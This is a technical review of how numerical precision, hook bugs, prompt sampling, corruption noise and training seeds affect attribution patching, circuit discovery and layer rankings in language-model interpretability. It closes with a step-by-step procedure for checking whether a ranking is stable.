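That might matter little in this model, since zeroing the same MLP outputs at image tokens raised the validation loss only from 0.653 to 0.697. Zeroing them at text tokens raised it to 1.33, so detaching them there could hide a large part of a layer's effect.

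### Errors in the hooks and in the approximation

*Characterize Then Distill* estimated the effects of removing each of 1,600 attention heads in Qwen3-14B, which ran in bf16. A hook, a piece of code that reads or edits activations during a run, had accidentally cut the gradient at every layer. The estimates therefore included only each head's direct path to the output and missed any effect through later attention layers. Zero attributions at earlier tokens revealed the error.

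The study compared both versions of the hook with exact ablations of all the heads, at ten decisions in one document:

| | Faulty hook | Corrected hook |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the exact effects | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Same, for heads above the noise floor | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Share of the top 20 heads' effect recovered | 48% | 92% |

Correcting the hook therefore removed most of the disagreement without changing the precision. The faulty hook also favours late layers, because earlier layers have more indirect paths to the output. On a larger sample of 50 documents, the corrected hook moved two heads in layer 27 into the top eight for one type of decision.

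The remaining gap between the correlation of 0.84 and 1 could come from the linear approximation, rounding or both. Random variation between runs seems to explain little of it, since excluding heads with effects below 0.14 raised the correlation by only 0.01. The study treated those effects as indistinguishable from zero because 0.14 is three times the standard deviation of the margin across identical forward passes (0.046). An effect is a difference between two runs, so if their errors are independent, the threshold should be about 0.20. Excluding small effects also can't test for a rounding error that repeats on every run.

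*When Attribution Patching Lies* gives a better idea of the linear error. Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching misjudged the five components with the largest true effects by an average of 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. For GPT-2 completing a sentence with the right name, the error was 18%. Adding the quadratic term in five small steps cut it to 3%. Since this term corrects for curvature, most of the original error must have come from the linear approximation, not rounding.

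The same correction helped much less on factual questions. For Pythia-410M, it reduced the error only from 69% to 64%, and averaging the gradient at ten points along the patch gave almost the same result. In exact arithmetic, both methods should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Too few steps, rounding, or a mismatch between the gradient and the intervention could explain the remaining error.

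These errors can keep an important component off a shortlist. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 attributions would have missed it. Nanda recommends attribution patching as a first screen to choose components for such checks, and notes that overlooking an important component is worse than including an unimportant one.

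### How direct interventions compare

Direct interventions also fail when the numerical precision is low enough. *PAHQ* (Wang and colleagues) reports that in an 8-bit search of GPT-2, the score for identifying the right connections fell from 0.98 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.96 in a 16-bit version that kept the attention head under test in fp32.

A gradient-based search scored 0.71 on the same task, so here the approximation lowered the score far more than the move to 16 bits did. On a task about comparing years, the gradient-based search scored slightly higher than the direct search on one measure, 0.89 to 0.87. Wang and colleagues did not run the gradient-based search at different precisions.

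*When Attribution Patching Lies* and *Characterize Then Distill* both compared attribution scores with interventions, but neither compared bf16 with fp32, so the evidence on attributions themselves concerns the linear approximation and the hooks, not precision. Lee and *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* did measure the effect of precision, but on training gradients. It is reasonable to infer that gradient-based layer rankings are less stable in bf16 than rankings from direct interventions for the early layers of Gemma-4 on long prompts. This is much less certain for short prompts in other models, where the final rounding of the logits could even make the direct method less stable.

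## How much does the choice of seed change the result?

A seed affects only the parts of a study that draw random numbers, so what agreement across seeds shows depends on what those numbers determined. Two researchers who both report "the same result with five seeds" may therefore have run very different experiments.

| What the random numbers determine | What stays fixed | What agreement across seeds shows |
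|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the scores | The model and the prompts | The program repeats its own result |
| Which prompts or donor activations enter the analysis | The model | The result holds for other samples from the same source |
| The noise added to corrupt a prompt | The model and the clean prompts | The result does not depend on one draw of noise |
| The initial weights or the order of the training data | The architecture and the data | Other models trained in the same way give the same result |

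A donor activation is the stored activation that a researcher patches into another run.

Most of the measurements concern attention heads or **edges**, the connections between two parts of a model, and few concern whole layers. Researchers usually compare two sets of heads or edges by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

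The overlap ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If two sets of seven heads share five, nine different heads appear in total and the overlap is 5/9, or 0.56. Two analyses can select heads in the same layers and still have a low overlap. For example, if one selects only head 2 of layer 14 and the other selects only head 5 of layer 14, the overlap is 0.

### Seeds that change nothing

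Running a frozen model on fixed prompts uses no random numbers, so the seed does not affect its scores. The main exception is dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training and stays on if a researcher forgets to switch the model to evaluation mode. Non-deterministic kernels can also make scores differ between runs, but the seed does not control those differences.

An experiment by Li and colleagues on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, shows how easily such a seed can look like a replication. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a request to answer "various" or "successful". They compared prompts containing 50 Bs with prompts containing 150, and searched for a set of at most 12 heads that accounts for the change in the margin. They ran the search in bf16 with five seeds.

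In three of the four orderings Li and colleagues used, the rule fixes the whole sequence. For example, if all the Bs come first, only one prompt with 50 Bs is possible. The evaluation used 96 rows for each count, so five seeds gave 480 rows with the same text. The search selected one head when the Bs came first, 12 when the Cs came first and three when the symbols alternated, and each set was identical for all five seeds. Li and colleagues point out that this does not test whether the sets would be stable on new prompts.

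In the fourth ordering, the seed shuffles the symbols, so each seed gives different prompts. The selected sets had about seven heads each and were no longer identical. The lowest overlap between any two of the three sets documented in the paper was 5/9. This is far above chance, since two random sets of seven heads, drawn from 384, would share 0.13 heads on average.

The selection of heads varied more than their combined effect. Ablating the selected set removed 87% of the contrast on average, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points across seeds. Several heads may have similar effects, so the search can replace one with another without changing the combined effect much.

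Repeated inputs can also make a result look more precise than it is. When Li and colleagues tested the head selected for the Bs-first ordering on the Cs-first ordering, the recovery score was 0.129 with a standard deviation of 0.000. The deviation was zero only because the program ran the same calculation five times. Such repeats don't reveal rounding error either, because a bf16 run with the same kernels and batch size usually repeats its errors exactly.

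Changes to the prompts or the answer words can matter more than the seed. The single head selected for the Bs-first ordering is in layer 10, while the three example heads the paper lists for the Cs-first ordering are in layers 13, 19 and 20. When Li and colleagues replaced the two answer words and repeated the search, the average overlap with the original sets was 0.61 for "yes" and "no" but 0.24 for "cat" and "dog".

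The paper also tests Pythia-410M on a separate task, in which the model reads 16 short reports and answers whether more of them support one state than another. Ablating eight heads chosen on symbolic prompts lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in the bf16 study and by 7.4 points in the fp32 study. This 0.8-point difference isn't reliable evidence about the effect of precision, because the studies also differed in their seeds and test data. The bf16 figure is an average over five seeds on three pairs of states, whereas the fp32 study used one seed to select heads and tested them on eight sets of states with more varied wording.

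### New prompts for the same model

The more a component's effect varies between prompts, the more prompts a stable ranking needs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for the edges of GPT-2 Small. For each prompt and edge, they replaced the edge's clean activation with the corrupted one and recorded the change in the output. The two tasks were completing a sentence with the right name and completing "The war lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" with a later year.

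The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, was often about 0.5 for these directly measured effects. At that value, an edge with a mean effect of 0.10 would have a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts.

The more edges' effects vary, the more prompts are needed to tell the edges apart. Suppose two edges have mean effects of 0.10 and 0.09, both with a coefficient of variation of 0.5, and their effects vary independently. It takes about 180 prompts for the difference between their averages to reach two standard errors, or about 720 if the coefficient is 1.

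The measurements support only the claim that an edge's effect depends on the prompt. Méloux and colleagues go further and conclude that the effect is a volatile random variable and not a fixed property of the edge. Some of the variation between prompts may not change how edges rank. If the model responds twice as strongly to one prompt as to another, every edge's effect may double, which raises each edge's coefficient of variation without changing their order. In that case, far fewer than 180 prompts might be enough to rank the edges.

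The team also scored the same edges by **edge attribution patching** (EAP), which applies attribution patching's gradient estimate to edges. The coefficient of variation rose, often above 1, which Méloux and colleagues attribute to noise in the approximation. But EAP generally gave both a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the direct measurement, so the ratio rose because the mean fell proportionally more. A small denominator can make the ratio large even when the absolute variation is modest, as with a patching score that has a tiny contrast.

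### From unstable scores to unstable circuits

A circuit search averages these scores over prompts and keeps the edges whose average passes a threshold. This can amplify small differences, because an edge drops out of the circuit if its average moves from just above the threshold to just below it.

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits with a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing prompts from the existing dataset with replacement. They made 100 such datasets for each combination of model and task. The tasks included a third one, which asked for the verb form that agrees with a noun. They ran the full search on each dataset using EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. They also ran searches on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts.

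| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Right name | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Right name | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Right name | GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb form | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
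| Verb form | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Verb form | GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The average bootstrap overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges.

Some of these circuits are very small. GPT-2 Small's perfect score on verb forms probably reflects a circuit with only one edge, the size the paper lists for it under most settings. In one of the paper's comparisons, the circuit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the name task had seven edges, and replacing just two of them would lower the overlap to 0.56.

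The bootstrap gave lower overlaps than paraphrasing, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But the datasets may also differ in other ways. On the name task, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test but only 15% in the test with new datasets. A difference that large is hard to explain by resampling alone, so the table's columns do not cleanly separate the effects of wording and sampling.

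The search settings also affected the result. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task about years, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly better by this measure. Because of such results, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps only the edges that survive several settings.

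The top entries in a list can stay the same even when many of the lower ones change. Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once for GPT-2 Small on the task about years and collected 330 circuits. Of the 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and about half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits. But the edge from the layer 10 MLP to the output appeared in 91.5%, and the edge from the layer 9 MLP to the layer 10 MLP in 89.1%. A claim that the layer 10 MLP contributes directly to the output would therefore be much safer than a claim about the complete circuit. The study did not compute layer rankings, so the overlaps in the table don't show how often the top layer would change.

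### A scoring rule that reduces the variation

Better scores may reduce the number of prompts needed. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which changes how EAP-IG combines its gradients.

Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ equal steps. Let $a^k$ be one number in an edge's activation after step $k$, and let $g^k$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to that number. The two scores are

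$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. CEAP's weights vary between steps because the activation moves unevenly, even though the input moves evenly.

In an invented case with two steps, edges A and B both move from 0 to 1, and both have a gradient of 2 at the start and 0 after the first step.

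| | Activation at the start, middle and end | True change in output | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 0, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Edge B | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Edge A moves mostly while the output is still responding, and edge B moves mostly afterwards. EAP-IG gives them equal scores, although A changes the output nine times as much.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance, the exact quantity that CEAP approximates, always ranks such edges correctly if the output is a sum of separate branches. Suppose that branch $b$ contributes $f_b(y_b)$, where $y_b$ is its activation. Adding up the gradient times each tiny movement of $y_b$ gives

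$$\int \nabla f_b \cdot dy_b = f_b(y_b^{\text{clean}}) - f_b(y_b^{\text{corrupted}})$$

This is exactly the effect of patching that branch alone, so the scores must rank the branches in the same order as the effects do. EAP-IG does not guarantee this. The proof does not cover a whole transformer, because later layers combine the branches in nonlinear ways. It also assumes exact gradients, so CEAP would also have the bf16 errors that Lee found in the early layers of Gemma-4.

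Wu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three kinds of task. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, searched for a circuit in each subset, and compared all six pairs of circuits. Both CEAP and EAP-IG used 200 steps. They report that the overlap with CEAP was higher than or on par with the overlap with EAP-IG, and that the two methods' circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, so the improvement did not come from selecting stable but irrelevant edges. Six pairs from four samples give only a rough estimate of the variation. The results also concern edges, so they do not show that CEAP would stabilise a ranking of layers.

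### Different wordings can use different circuits

Adding more prompts cannot produce a stable ranking of components if the model uses different components for different kinds of prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The prompts came from many templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also found that different templates activated different circuits on two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

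Part of this separation may arise because the templates require different things. After "The dogs that the cat", the next verb agrees with the last noun. After "The dog from the parks", it agrees with an earlier noun, so the model has to carry information across several words. The two tasks could plausibly need different components, even though both can be called verb agreement.

Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with the overlaps of about 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a dataset before selecting a circuit, which can hide differences between prompts. Méloux and colleagues also did not paraphrase the verb task, where the two groups appeared.

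If a study's prompts come from two templates that favor different layers, changing the seed can change the share of prompts from each. Suppose layer 14 ranks first on one template and layer 17 on the other. Layer 14 may then rank first in a sample with 60% of its prompts from the first template, and layer 17 in a sample with 40%. Using more prompts would make the average more stable, but it would still combine two different results, and the ranking would depend on the mix of templates the researcher chose. It would be better to report a separate ranking for each template.

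Wu and colleagues go further and doubt that a single circuit can explain a whole task. They call finding one impossible in the conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* and infeasible in the full paper's introduction, but say only that it may be challenging in the full paper's abstract. The mildest wording fits the evidence best, since the tests cover a few tasks in small models. Training models to have mostly zero weights did not clearly solve the problem. As the weights became sparser, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks.

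### Why small contrasts give extreme results

Even prompts from one template can give wildly different scores. To compare a circuit with the full model, Wu and colleagues use a measure called unfaithfulness:

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

Here $Q$ is the contrast between the clean and corrupted prompts, measured in probabilities for the verb task. A perfect circuit scores 0. On one verb prompt, a circuit with 31 edges scored 0.267, but adding more edges raised the score to about 80.

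This variation comes mainly from a small denominator, which probably also caused the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found. Prompts with a small contrast tended to have the largest values of $U$ but the smallest absolute gaps between the circuit and the model, so Wu and colleagues regard most of the variation as harmless.

Wu and colleagues also found that the scores themselves change, which is more relevant to rankings. When the contrast is large, the most important edges contribute much more than when it is small, while the contributions of minor edges change only a little. They call this **selective contribution scaling**. They checked the correlations behind it on all three tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and the trends held up well.

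These invented scores show what it could mean for a ranking:

| | Large contrast | Small contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Leading edge | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Next edge | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Typical minor edge | 0.02 | 0.015 |

An error of up to 0.015 in each score cannot change the order of the two leading edges in the first column, where they are 0.20 apart. It could change their order in the second column, where the gap is only 0.02, and could also lift a minor edge above the second-ranked one. Low-contrast prompts may therefore give less stable rankings even when the scores are not divided by the contrast. Wu and colleagues did not test this, and it would apply to layers only if the layers' total effects scale similarly.

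### Seeds for corruption noise

The seed also matters when a researcher corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the landmark's name instead of swapping in another landmark. Each seed gives different noise, which changes the corrupted run and the baseline for the patching score.

Méloux and colleagues tested this kind of corruption in GPT-2 Small with noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between the resulting circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2. Changing the amplitude could also change which circuit was found. Averaging over many noise draws can reduce the effect of the seed, but the result will still depend on the amplitude.

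The choice between noise and replacement has been a known problem since 2023, when Zhang and Nanda compared the two. In GPT-2 XL, the peak near layer 16 was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, depending on how many neighbouring MLPs they patched at once.

They found that replacement and noise disagreed in similar ways about attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the name task. When the metric was the probability of the right answer, replacement identified one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, while noise identified none. Noise identified one of the two heads that detect a repeated name, which replacement missed. Noise also made one head in layer 0 appear to hurt performance, although earlier work found that this head helps.

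Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike anything it normally processes. They therefore recommend replacement, but they do not claim that every result from noise is wrong. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. Replacement also needs no noise seed, although the researcher still has to choose which landmark to put in.

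### Models trained from different seeds

Changing the training seed produces a different model because it changes the initial weights and may change the order of the training data. Two such models can perform equally well while dividing the computation differently among their layers.

For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 26 designs from scratch. They trained 50 copies of each 2-, 4- or 8-layer design and five copies of each 12-layer design, which was the size of GPT-2 Small. Copies of the same design differed only in their random seed.

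Head 3 in one copy may not correspond to head 3 in another, so the researchers had to match the heads first. They gave each copy the same 100 prompts and recorded the attention weights of every head. For each head in a reference copy, they found the head in the same layer of each of the other copies with the most similar weights, measured by cosine similarity. They then averaged these best matches over the other copies.

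Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to match. In one 8-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8-layer and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. Similarity also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

Attention weights are never negative, so their cosine similarity cannot fall below 0, and choosing the best match raises it further. A value of 0.70 therefore indicates less agreement than it may seem to. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled other heads in their own layer more closely, which makes a good match easier to find. Some of the dip in the middle layers may be because those heads are more distinctive.

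The choice of optimiser also made a difference. Replacing Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made the heads more similar across copies in the deeper designs but had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. Equal performance is therefore weak evidence that two models work the same way internally.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads in all the designs, perhaps because different sets of heads can write similar information to the stream. The comparison is only approximate, however, because Bali and colleagues used a different measure for the stream, centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares which prompts have similar hidden states in each model and ignores rotations of the whole space, so a CKA score of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a cosine similarity of 0.7.

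None of these results is a layer ranking. Two heads can look at the same tokens but write different things to the residual stream, and residual streams can be similar even when different layers changed the answer. Bali and colleagues ablated individual heads and found that, in later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more, but the correlations were small and noisy.

Their most direct evidence about layers comes from a version of the matching in which a head could match any head in any layer. Most heads still matched best with a head at the same depth, but in the middle of the model many of the best matches were in neighbouring layers. If layer 5 ranks first in attribution in one copy and layer 6 ranks first in another, the two models may be doing the same thing one layer apart.

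A difference between two models' top layers can therefore be real. If layer 14 ranks first in model A on ten samples of prompts, and layer 17 ranks first in model B on the same ten samples, sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The two models probably use different layers, although in bf16 all ten samples could still share a rounding error that favours one layer. If the top layer instead switches between 14 and 17 from sample to sample within each model, a single ranking from each would not show that the models differ.

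How much the training seed matters also depends on the claim. The claim that layer 14 of the published Pythia-410M model supplies an answer is about one set of weights, so results from models trained with other seeds can't refute it. Evidence from several independently trained models is needed to show that models of this kind recall facts in their middle layers.

The PolyPythias project (2025) provides models from fifty training runs in the Pythia family. According to Bali and colleagues, the project trained several sizes of Pythia from up to nine seeds and mainly studied how stable their performance was and how well probes could read linguistic features from them. These results do not show which layer an intervention would identify.

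Fine-tuning with different seeds produces different models, even when they all start from the same trained weights. The seed may determine the order of the examples, the dropout or the initial values of the added LoRA matrices. We might expect the layers of two fine-tuned copies to correspond more closely than those of two models trained from scratch, but fine-tuning can still change which layer has the largest effect when patched.

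## How can a layer ranking be checked for instability?

A researcher can test a layer ranking by repeating the sweep and changing one thing at a time:

1. Patch a run with its own activations, which should have no effect.
2. Repeat the sweep at another batch size.
3. Repeat it in true fp32.
4. Repeat it with new prompts and, if the corruption is random, new noise.
5. Group the results by margin.

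The early steps provide a baseline for the later ones. If changing the batch size already makes two layers trade places in the ranking, then seeing them trade places between bf16 and fp32 is only weak evidence that precision is the cause.

The ablation method should stay the same throughout, because a different method can change the ranking for reasons unrelated to noise. In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. They then re-scored the GPT-2 name circuit, whose published score was 87%. Scores could exceed 100% or fall below 0%, depending on whether they ablated components or edges, which replacement values they used, and at which tokens they ablated.

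Some of these disagreements are legitimate. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The model used one edge only for the positions of the tokens. Replacing the edge's activation with zeros destroys that information, but replacing it with an activation from another prompt preserves it, because the positions are the same in both prompts. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under the first method but not the second.

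### Measuring the noise floor

When a researcher patches a run with its own activations, the true effect is zero at every layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a patching study of why models use words they have been told to avoid, includes a similar check and finds that patching nothing reproduces the original probability exactly. *Encoded Early, Used Late* has a control that uses the same conversation as source and target.

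With the same batch size and deterministic kernels, the measured effect should be exactly zero. Any other value suggests a bug, such as a hook that converts activations to another format or writes them to the wrong token.

Both runs contain the same rounding errors, so a result of zero doesn't mean there are none. To measure the noise floor, the researcher can store the activations at a batch size of 1 and patch them into the same prompts in a batch of 32. The resulting effects come only from rounding. No published study appears to report this floor for each layer in bf16.

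In fp32, the floor may be zero on one machine but not on another. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changing the batch size in fp32 left the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B identical to the last bit on an A100 GPU. On an L4 GPU, the hidden states of Gemma-3-4B always changed, but only by about 5 parts in 10 million. In fp16 on an L4, the hidden states of Llama and Qwen changed by 0.17% and 0.13%.

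The second step is to repeat the real sweep, with the clean, corrupted and patched runs all at the new batch size. Patching in activations from a different prompt changes the model's internal state more than patching in activations from the same prompt, so rounding may affect the result differently.

### Comparing a change with its baseline

*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) is a good example of how to use such a baseline. It studies AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. For each input and random seed, the model generates five candidate structures and ranks them by a confidence-based score. Pazienza kept the inputs, weights and seeds fixed and measured how often the top candidate changed between processors. The baseline was how often it changed when the program was recompiled on the same type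 of processor.

| Change | Predictions with a new top candidate |
|---|---|
| Recompiling on either of two Google TPUs | 0% |
| Recompiling on an L4 GPU | 7.3% |
| Recompiling on an A100 GPU | 10.0% |
| Older TPU to newer TPU | 18.0% |
| Newer TPU to L4 | 20.7% |
| L4 to A100 | 12.0% |

Moving from the L4 to the A100 changed the top candidate in 12% of predictions, but recompiling on the A100 alone changed it in 10%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 5.7 percentage points, so this comparison doesn't clearly show a hardware effect. For the move from the newer TPU to the L4, the rate of change was 13.3 points above the L4's own baseline, with an interval from 8.7 to 18.0.

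The same comparison works for layers. If the top layer changes on 12% of prompts between bf16 and fp32, and on 10% between two batch sizes in bf16, switching to fp32 adds little to the variation already present in bf16.

Pazienza also tried a setting that forces deterministic operations. It made recompiled runs on the L4 identical but did not bring them closer to the TPU runs, and 21.0% of top candidates still differed.

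### Making sure that fp32 is really fp32

A GPU may multiply a model's matrices at lower precision even when the model is stored in fp32. Many NVIDIA GPUs have a faster mode called **TensorFloat-32** (TF32), which uses only the first 10 fraction bits of each input, the same number as fp16 has and 13 fewer than fp32. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2026), TF32 is off by default for matrix multiplication and on for convolutions. A researcher can request full precision by setting `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.fp32_precision` to `"ieee"`.

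Other software has different precision defaults. Pazienza notes that in JAX, the library AlphaFold 3 uses, fp32 matrix products run in TF32 on the GPUs and in bf16 on the TPUs unless the program requests higher precision.

These defaults can change the conclusion of an experiment. Pazienza varied the format of AlphaFold 3's trunk, the main part of the network, separately from the precision of the fp32 matrix products. The table shows how often the newer TPU and the L4 chose different top candidates:

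| Format of the trunk | Default matrix precision | Highest matrix precision |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| fp32 | 20.0% | 0.3% |

Someone who had only switched the trunk to fp32 would have concluded that precision hardly mattered.

A simple test for TF32 is to multiply a matrix of random fp32 numbers by the identity matrix. The result equals the input exactly in true fp32, but usually differs in TF32 because the GPU drops the last 13 fraction bits.

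The fp32 sweep should also use the bf16 sweep's weights, converted to fp32, and not a separately published fp32 version.

### Resampling prompts and noise

The fourth step tests whether the ranking holds on other prompts. *F02 — Seed Variance* describes a tool for this from Mechanistic Validity, a project that organises existing interpretability tests into a common framework. The tool draws a subset of prompts with each seed (20 by default), scores every subset, and reports the coefficient of variation. It also checks whether the difference between two circuits has the same sign for every seed. A researcher could compare two layers in the same way.

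According to the guide, results from a single seed are trustworthy if the coefficient of variation is below 0.02, but a layer ranking can still be unstable below that threshold. For example, if two layers have average effects of 0.500 and 0.495, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.015, then each effect has a standard deviation of about 0.0075 across seeds. This is larger than the 0.005 gap between the averages, so the layers could easily swap ranks from one seed to another.

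The guide's sign check, which treats a difference as not meaningful if even one seed reverses it, can be too strict. If layer 14 ranks above layer 17 on 95% of independent subsets, 20 subsets will all agree only about 36% of the time. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, their average over the 20 subsets will typically be about seven standard errors above zero. The check is useful for deciding whether one subset would have been enough, but the average is better for deciding which layer has the larger effect.

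Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M1 — Reliability* also asks for an interval based on at least 100 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the prompts. If a researcher draws these without replacement, the subsamples overlap so much that the interval for an average is only about half as wide as it should be. For a subsample containing a fraction $f$ of the prompts, the standard deviation of the average is

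$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2}{0.8}} = 0.5$$

times the true standard error. An ordinary bootstrap of the full sample size avoids this problem.

The bootstrap should resample whole prompt pairs, keeping all measurements from a pair together because they are not independent. *Encoded Early, Used Late* resamples pairs of conversations this way, and Pazienza resamples proteins together with all their seeds.

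If the corruption is random noise, the researcher should also redraw the noise while keeping the prompts fixed. Changing the noise and the prompts together would not show which one caused a different ranking.

### Grouping by margin

An overall rate of disagreement can hide a group of prompts on which the ranking is very unstable. Pazienza divided the AlphaFold 3 predictions into five equal groups by the gap between the two best scores. Between the two TPUs, the top candidate changed in 38.3% of predictions in the group with the smallest gaps and 6.7% in the group with the largest. Even in the group with the largest gaps, the top candidate changed in 13.3% of predictions between the newer TPU and the L4. Pazienza chose this analysis after seeing the main results and calls it exploratory.

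For layers, the closest equivalent is the gap between the two top-ranked layers, but grouping prompts by output margin and contrast is also useful. The groups should come from the fp32 run and stay the same for bf16, so both formats are compared on the same prompts. If the ranking is unstable only where the contrast is small, the researcher can report a ranking for the other prompts and state the restriction.

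### What to report

Many papers summarise the agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ layers, with $d_l$ the difference between layer $l$'s two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_l d_l^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This number can hide a change at the top because every layer counts equally:

| Change in a ranking of 24 layers | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| The top two layers swap | 0.999 |
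| The top layer falls to fifth | 0.991 |
| The bottom 12 layers reverse their order | 0.75 |

The first two changes would alter a paper's main claim but barely affect the correlation. The third lowers the correlation a lot, even though the layers involved may have almost no effect.

A researcher should report how often each layer ranks first and how much the top three or five layers overlap. The most informative figure is an interval for the gap between the two leading layers, because it shows how large any difference could be. She should calculate it on prompts she did not use to choose those two layers. Otherwise, the leader's score will tend to be too high, since a layer can rank first partly by luck.

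The scores should keep their full precision until after the ranking. In the AlphaFold 3 study, ranking by scores rounded to two decimals picked a different top candidate in 51.9% of predictions.

### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a first sweep has picked out layers 10, 14 and 17. The researcher then draws 200 new prompt pairs with each of five seeds and measures the three layers' average effects, in logits, on the same pairs in both formats.

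| Seed | Layer 10, fp32 | Layer 14, fp32 | Layer 17, fp32 | Layer 10, bf16 | Layer 14, bf16 | Layer 17, bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

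In the earlier steps, changing the batch size moved the layers' average effects by up to 0.02 in bf16 and by almost nothing in fp32. The results for the two leading layers are:

| | fp32 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 ranks first | 4 of 5 seeds | 2 of 5 seeds |
| Average lead of layer 14 over layer 17 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 95% interval for that lead | −0.02 to 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.03 |
| Smallest lead of either layer over layer 10 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

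The intervals use a t-distribution because there are only five samples.

She can choose between three conclusions:

- **One layer**, if the same layer leads in both formats, the interval for its lead excludes zero in each, and the lead is more than twice the noise floor.
- **A band of layers**, if she cannot separate the leading layers from each other but can separate all of them from the rest.
- **No ranking**, if she cannot separate even the leading group from the rest.

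In this example, she reports a band containing layers 14 and 17, because both intervals for the difference between them include zero and both layers are far ahead of layer 10 in all ten runs. She could have reported layer 14 alone if layer 17's effects had been 0.30 lower throughout, and she could not have ranked the three layers at all if layer 10's had been 0.48 higher throughout.

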